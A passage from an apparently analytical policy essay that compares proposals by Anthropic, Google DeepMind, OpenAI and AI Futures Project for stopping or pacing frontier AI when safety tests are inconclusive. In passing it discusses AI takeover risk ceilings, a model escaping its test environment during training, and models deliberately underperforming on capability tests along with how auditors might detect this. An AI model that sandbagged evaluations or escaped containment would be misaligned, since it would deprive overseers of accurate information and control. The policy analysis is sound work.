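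The draft uses the same amounts of harm as California's SB 53, but it requires a catastrophic risk to be foreseeable and imminent, while SB 53 requires it to be foreseeable and material. Requiring imminence excludes most cases in which the evidence is inconclusive. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster in the next few years has an expected cost of $10 billion, but a judge would have trouble calling it imminent. The 2025 biology trial would not have justified a stop either, because nobody could infer from it that an attack was near.

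If evaluators couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous, they would have no imminent risk to report. The release would go ahead, and the department might learn of their doubt only from the developer's published reports.

The draft also leaves out automated AI research as a ground for stopping a model, although Amodei listed it among his four risks. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in the June framework. The bill keeps independent evaluation and a power to block, but "imminent" is a much stricter standard than "significant".

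There is a good case for involving a judge. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to show a court its evidence against Fable 5, and Anthropic's tests of other models might well have defeated the request. But officials who were merely unsure could then no longer stop a model, even for a few weeks.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. That bill would give the government authority to halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

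### What changed in November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went much further six weeks later. He still rejects a general pause, but he outlines a law with five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
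- Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, in an arrangement similar to bank supervision.
- For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer can't use a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models, except in safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
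- An agency such as CAISI sets capability thresholds. Regulators can block the training or deployment of models that pass a threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

The trigger is again an unacceptable risk rather than an imminent one, and the power now covers training and internal use, where much of the trouble in 2026 began. The two texts also differ on state law. The October draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while Amodei says in his essay that states should mostly be free to go further than Congress. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that an Anthropic policy lead had already promised to change the draft's language on this point.

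Tech Trenches considers the draft a better guide to what Anthropic wants, because the company wrote it for legislators' staff and the public saw it only through a leak. A kinder explanation is that Anthropic drafted what it thought Congress might pass. Its June framework says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and adapt it later. Either way, the draft is more concrete than Amodei's waiting period, for which he names no bill, sponsor or committee.

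InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) also describes the fifth principle as linking the pace of development to progress in safeguards. How the principle would apply to an inconclusive test depends on how the agency writes the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values. If the agency chose a score on virology questions, everyone would know whether a model had passed the threshold, but not how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory. If it had passed, the developer would have to improve its safeguards despite that uncertainty. If the agency chose "substantial help to novices", the results could be ambiguous, as in the biology trial, and someone would have to decide whether an unclear result counts as passing the threshold.

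### How much a waiting period buys

The proposed waiting period, like Anthropic's 14-day rule, does not require a finding of danger. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The time gained by the proposed wait depends on how many models are still to come. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI is six generations of Claude away from the level that worries him. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days. Six of Anthropic's 14-day waits, which Häggström finds hopelessly inadequate, would total 84 days. These totals are upper limits on the time gained, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

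In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment. On Häggström's assumption, the proposed law would provide about one extra year at best.

Another objection is that the wait ends regardless of what anyone has learned. Amodei answers that an agency could extend it. But the agency would have to act, and presumably justify doing so, while the developer would only have to wait. If the evidence were still inconclusive on day 90, development would continue by default. A wait that lasted until the agency cleared the model would reverse that default and be much closer to a rule-out standard.

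### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that a new standards body test AI systems for deception and for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the US securities industry funds and the government oversees. AI developers would fund the new body, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats.

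At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the idea, and that Elon Musk called it a good starting point.

Moving from voluntary to mandatory testing would reverse the default when a result is inconclusive. During the voluntary stage, the developer could release its model anyway. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". In the mandatory stage, an inconclusive result would presumably not be a pass, so the developer would have to hold the model back. However, the body would set its own pass mark, and it could pass any model that no test proves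 dangerous.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, expects the body to be slow. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compares it to the queue at a driving-licence office and points out that the FAA and the drug regulator take years to approve new products. Hassabis's 30-day limit is meant to make decisions much quicker. But the biology trial took more than a year to set up and run, so a body that had to decide within 30 days would often have to rely on unclear evidence. If it waited for better evidence, it would be slow, as Sacks expects.

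The proposal also stops at release. A model that broke out of its test environment during training would never have reached the body.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's proposals apply earlier but are less complete. In September, it called for safety cases before training continues. In a statement on 30 November, it proposed capability thresholds tied to how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that the statement sets no numerical threshold or timeline and names no body to enforce it.

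Both ideas would make stopping the default in some inconclusive cases. A developer that can't make a convincing safety case would have to stop training. If thresholds depend on monitorability, poor visibility could be a reason to hold a model back, even when no test has shown that it is dangerous. That would suit a case like Anthropic's accidental training on written reasoning.

The value of a safety case depends on who checks it, though. The safety case for OpenAI's September training run relied on a false assumption about internet access, so a rule that let OpenAI approve its own case would have let the run go ahead. An outside reviewer might have asked how the company had tested its filters, but OpenAI has not said who the reviewer should be.

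### Ceilings on computing power and risk

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is the most detailed of these plans. The group calls its ideas tentative, having spent about a week on them, and lists four options that the US government could impose:

- A temporary pause, for instance by requiring developers to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. This would leave 5% for making models more capable.
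- A rule that developers may use a model in AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk, with outside assessors to estimate whether each company is below it.

The first three do not depend on test results, so a model with an inconclusive test would get the same treatment as any other. The nine-month rule is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. Under it, the public would usually get a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one. The rule would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage that work. Like Amodei's wait, it would end without anyone having shown that the model is safe.

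AI Futures Project prefers the fourth option if the government can make it work. Several outside organisations with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's operations over the coming period lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, and the company would have to keep that average below a limit such as 1% per month.

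AI Futures Project itself calls that limit enormously high compared with aviation's. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined chance of a takeover would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. If the slower pace stretched the period to 36 months, it would be about 66%. The group derived the limit from what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China, so it reflects competition more than the risk people would accept.

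Under a risk ceiling, assessors have to give a number even when the evidence is unclear. Suppose three of them estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. The average, 1.23%, is above the ceiling, so the company has to reduce the risk or stop. If the government used the median instead, the figure would be 0.5% and the company could continue. The seemingly technical choice of how to combine the estimates therefore determines whether the company can continue when the evidence is inconclusive.

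The table gives the answers to the four questions for each plan, and the fate of a model whose tests are inconclusive.

| Proposal | Who writes the criterion? | Who judges whether it is met? | What is the default? | Who can enforce a stop? | What happens after an inconclusive test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June essay | Congress, in general terms | Outside testers, then the government | Going on | The government | The release goes ahead unless officials find the remaining risk unacceptable |
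| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, with figures for the harm | Registered evaluators, the Commerce Department and a judge | Going on | A federal judge | The release goes ahead, because doubt is not an imminent risk |
| Amodei's November essay | Congress, with thresholds from an agency | Government or licensed testers, then regulators | A wait of 60 to 90 days before use in AI research; otherwise going on below the thresholds | Regulators | The wait ends unless the agency extends it; release depends on how the agency writes the thresholds |
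| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body | Going on at first; stopping once tests are mandatory | Nobody at first; later the US government | The developer decides at first; later the model probably stays off the US market |
| OpenAI's proposals | Not specified | Not specified | Stopping, if there is no adequate safety case | Not specified | Training stops unless someone accepts the safety case |
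| AI Futures Project, nine-month rule | The government | Auditors inside the company | Waiting | The government | The model waits nine months, like any other |
| AI Futures Project, risk ceiling | The government | Several outside assessors | Stopping above the ceiling | The government | The doubt goes into the estimates, and their average decides |

### An evaluator inside Anthropic

Most of these plans need someone who can closely observe what happens inside the company. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should slow down so that risk prevention could keep up, and suggested embedded evaluators as the first step. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would check that a developer follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training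 processes. These tasks do not include stopping development.

The best test of the idea so far is METR's stay at Anthropic from August to October. AI Futures Project describes METR's access to company systems as similar to an employee's, but treats being properly embedded in a company as a further step.

METR published its findings on 5 November. According to Tech Trenches' summary, Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly to help researchers rather than to work alone. METR found the evidence from Anthropic's staff very hard to interpret.

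One condition in Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a doubling of the pace, and METR's range includes values above and below that. METR had spent 78 days inside the company, with better access than any regulator has had, and still couldn't determine whether the pace had doubled. The waiting period Amodei proposes is about as long, at 60 to 90 days, and could easily end with the same uncertainty.

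Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw it, so its conclusions deserve more trust than an outsider's guess, but nobody else can check them. Giving a regulator the right to read the unredacted version would solve much of this problem without making any trade secrets public.

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. The report may have influenced that announcement, but Anthropic chose how to respond. An evaluator in the role Amodei describes can embarrass a company by publishing its findings, but it can't delay a training run.

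The other plans could give an evaluator's findings more force. Under the AI Futures Project's ceiling, a high enough estimate would oblige the company to act. Under Amodei's November outline, an evaluator could alert an agency that could block training. Under the October draft, an evaluator's report could lead to a court order, but only if the evaluator called the risk imminent.

### Gaming the rules

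Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that Meta or xAI would find hard to game, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too if they chose to. Anthropic already keeps an SB 53 compliance document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and he takes this as a sign that companies will write one version for the law and another for real use. He also worries that mandatory tests may change little, since the main developers already test their models.

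Capability thresholds give a developer a reason to make its model do badly on tests. AI Futures Project expects that auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

Shares of computing power have loopholes as well. For example, a developer could sell computing time to another firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell that data back. AI Futures Project would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on customers' data. It would also require them to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. If a company used its safety share to make models more capable, it would then do all the work and its rivals would benefit. The group concedes that too much openness could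 keep researchers from running safety experiments on a company's newest methods, because the methods would leak.

The risk ceiling, AI Futures Project's preferred option, is harder to protect from manipulation and depends most on the honesty of a few people. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could press them for high ones. AI Futures Project admits that nobody could prove such a judgement was biased, whereas an auditor can count how much computing power went where.

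### Who pays the judge?

The October draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an evaluator that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to be. The Gujarat pollution experiment went further by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. The government could assign evaluators from the Commerce Department's register in the same way.

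Hassabis's proposed body is closer to a central fund, because the companies would pay for it jointly and no single developer could replace it after an unwelcome verdict. The industry as a whole could still influence it through the budget. Hassabis would guard against this with an independent majority on the board. Sacks has the opposite worry, because he thinks the term "self-regulating" disguises a new government agency.

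Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control the off switch, Freedom Bunker reports. This criticism fits the November essay better than Anthropic's earlier proposals, since the June essay calls for protections against arbitrary decisions and the October draft puts a judge in charge. These safeguards make it harder to stop a model on inconclusive evidence, but officials who are allowed to act on doubt will sometimes use it as a pretext.

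### Do the rules protect the leaders?

Le Pogam also argues that rules only for companies with large legal teams let those companies write them and then shut others out. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just sold shares in an $81 billion offering can afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a waiting period much more easily than one still trying to reach the frontier.

The proposers reply that small companies would be exempt. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, and Anthropic's June framework applies only to companies above its revenue or research-spending limits. A company that spends more than $1 billion on AI research can probably afford to hire a few evaluators. Amodei also insists that complying with the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

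The objection is stronger against testing before release than against the waiting period. A queue for testing delays a newcomer when it has few other products to sell. The wait applies to a much more capable model, and depending on how Congress defines "much more capable," a company still catching up could keep using its newest model for research while the leaders waited.
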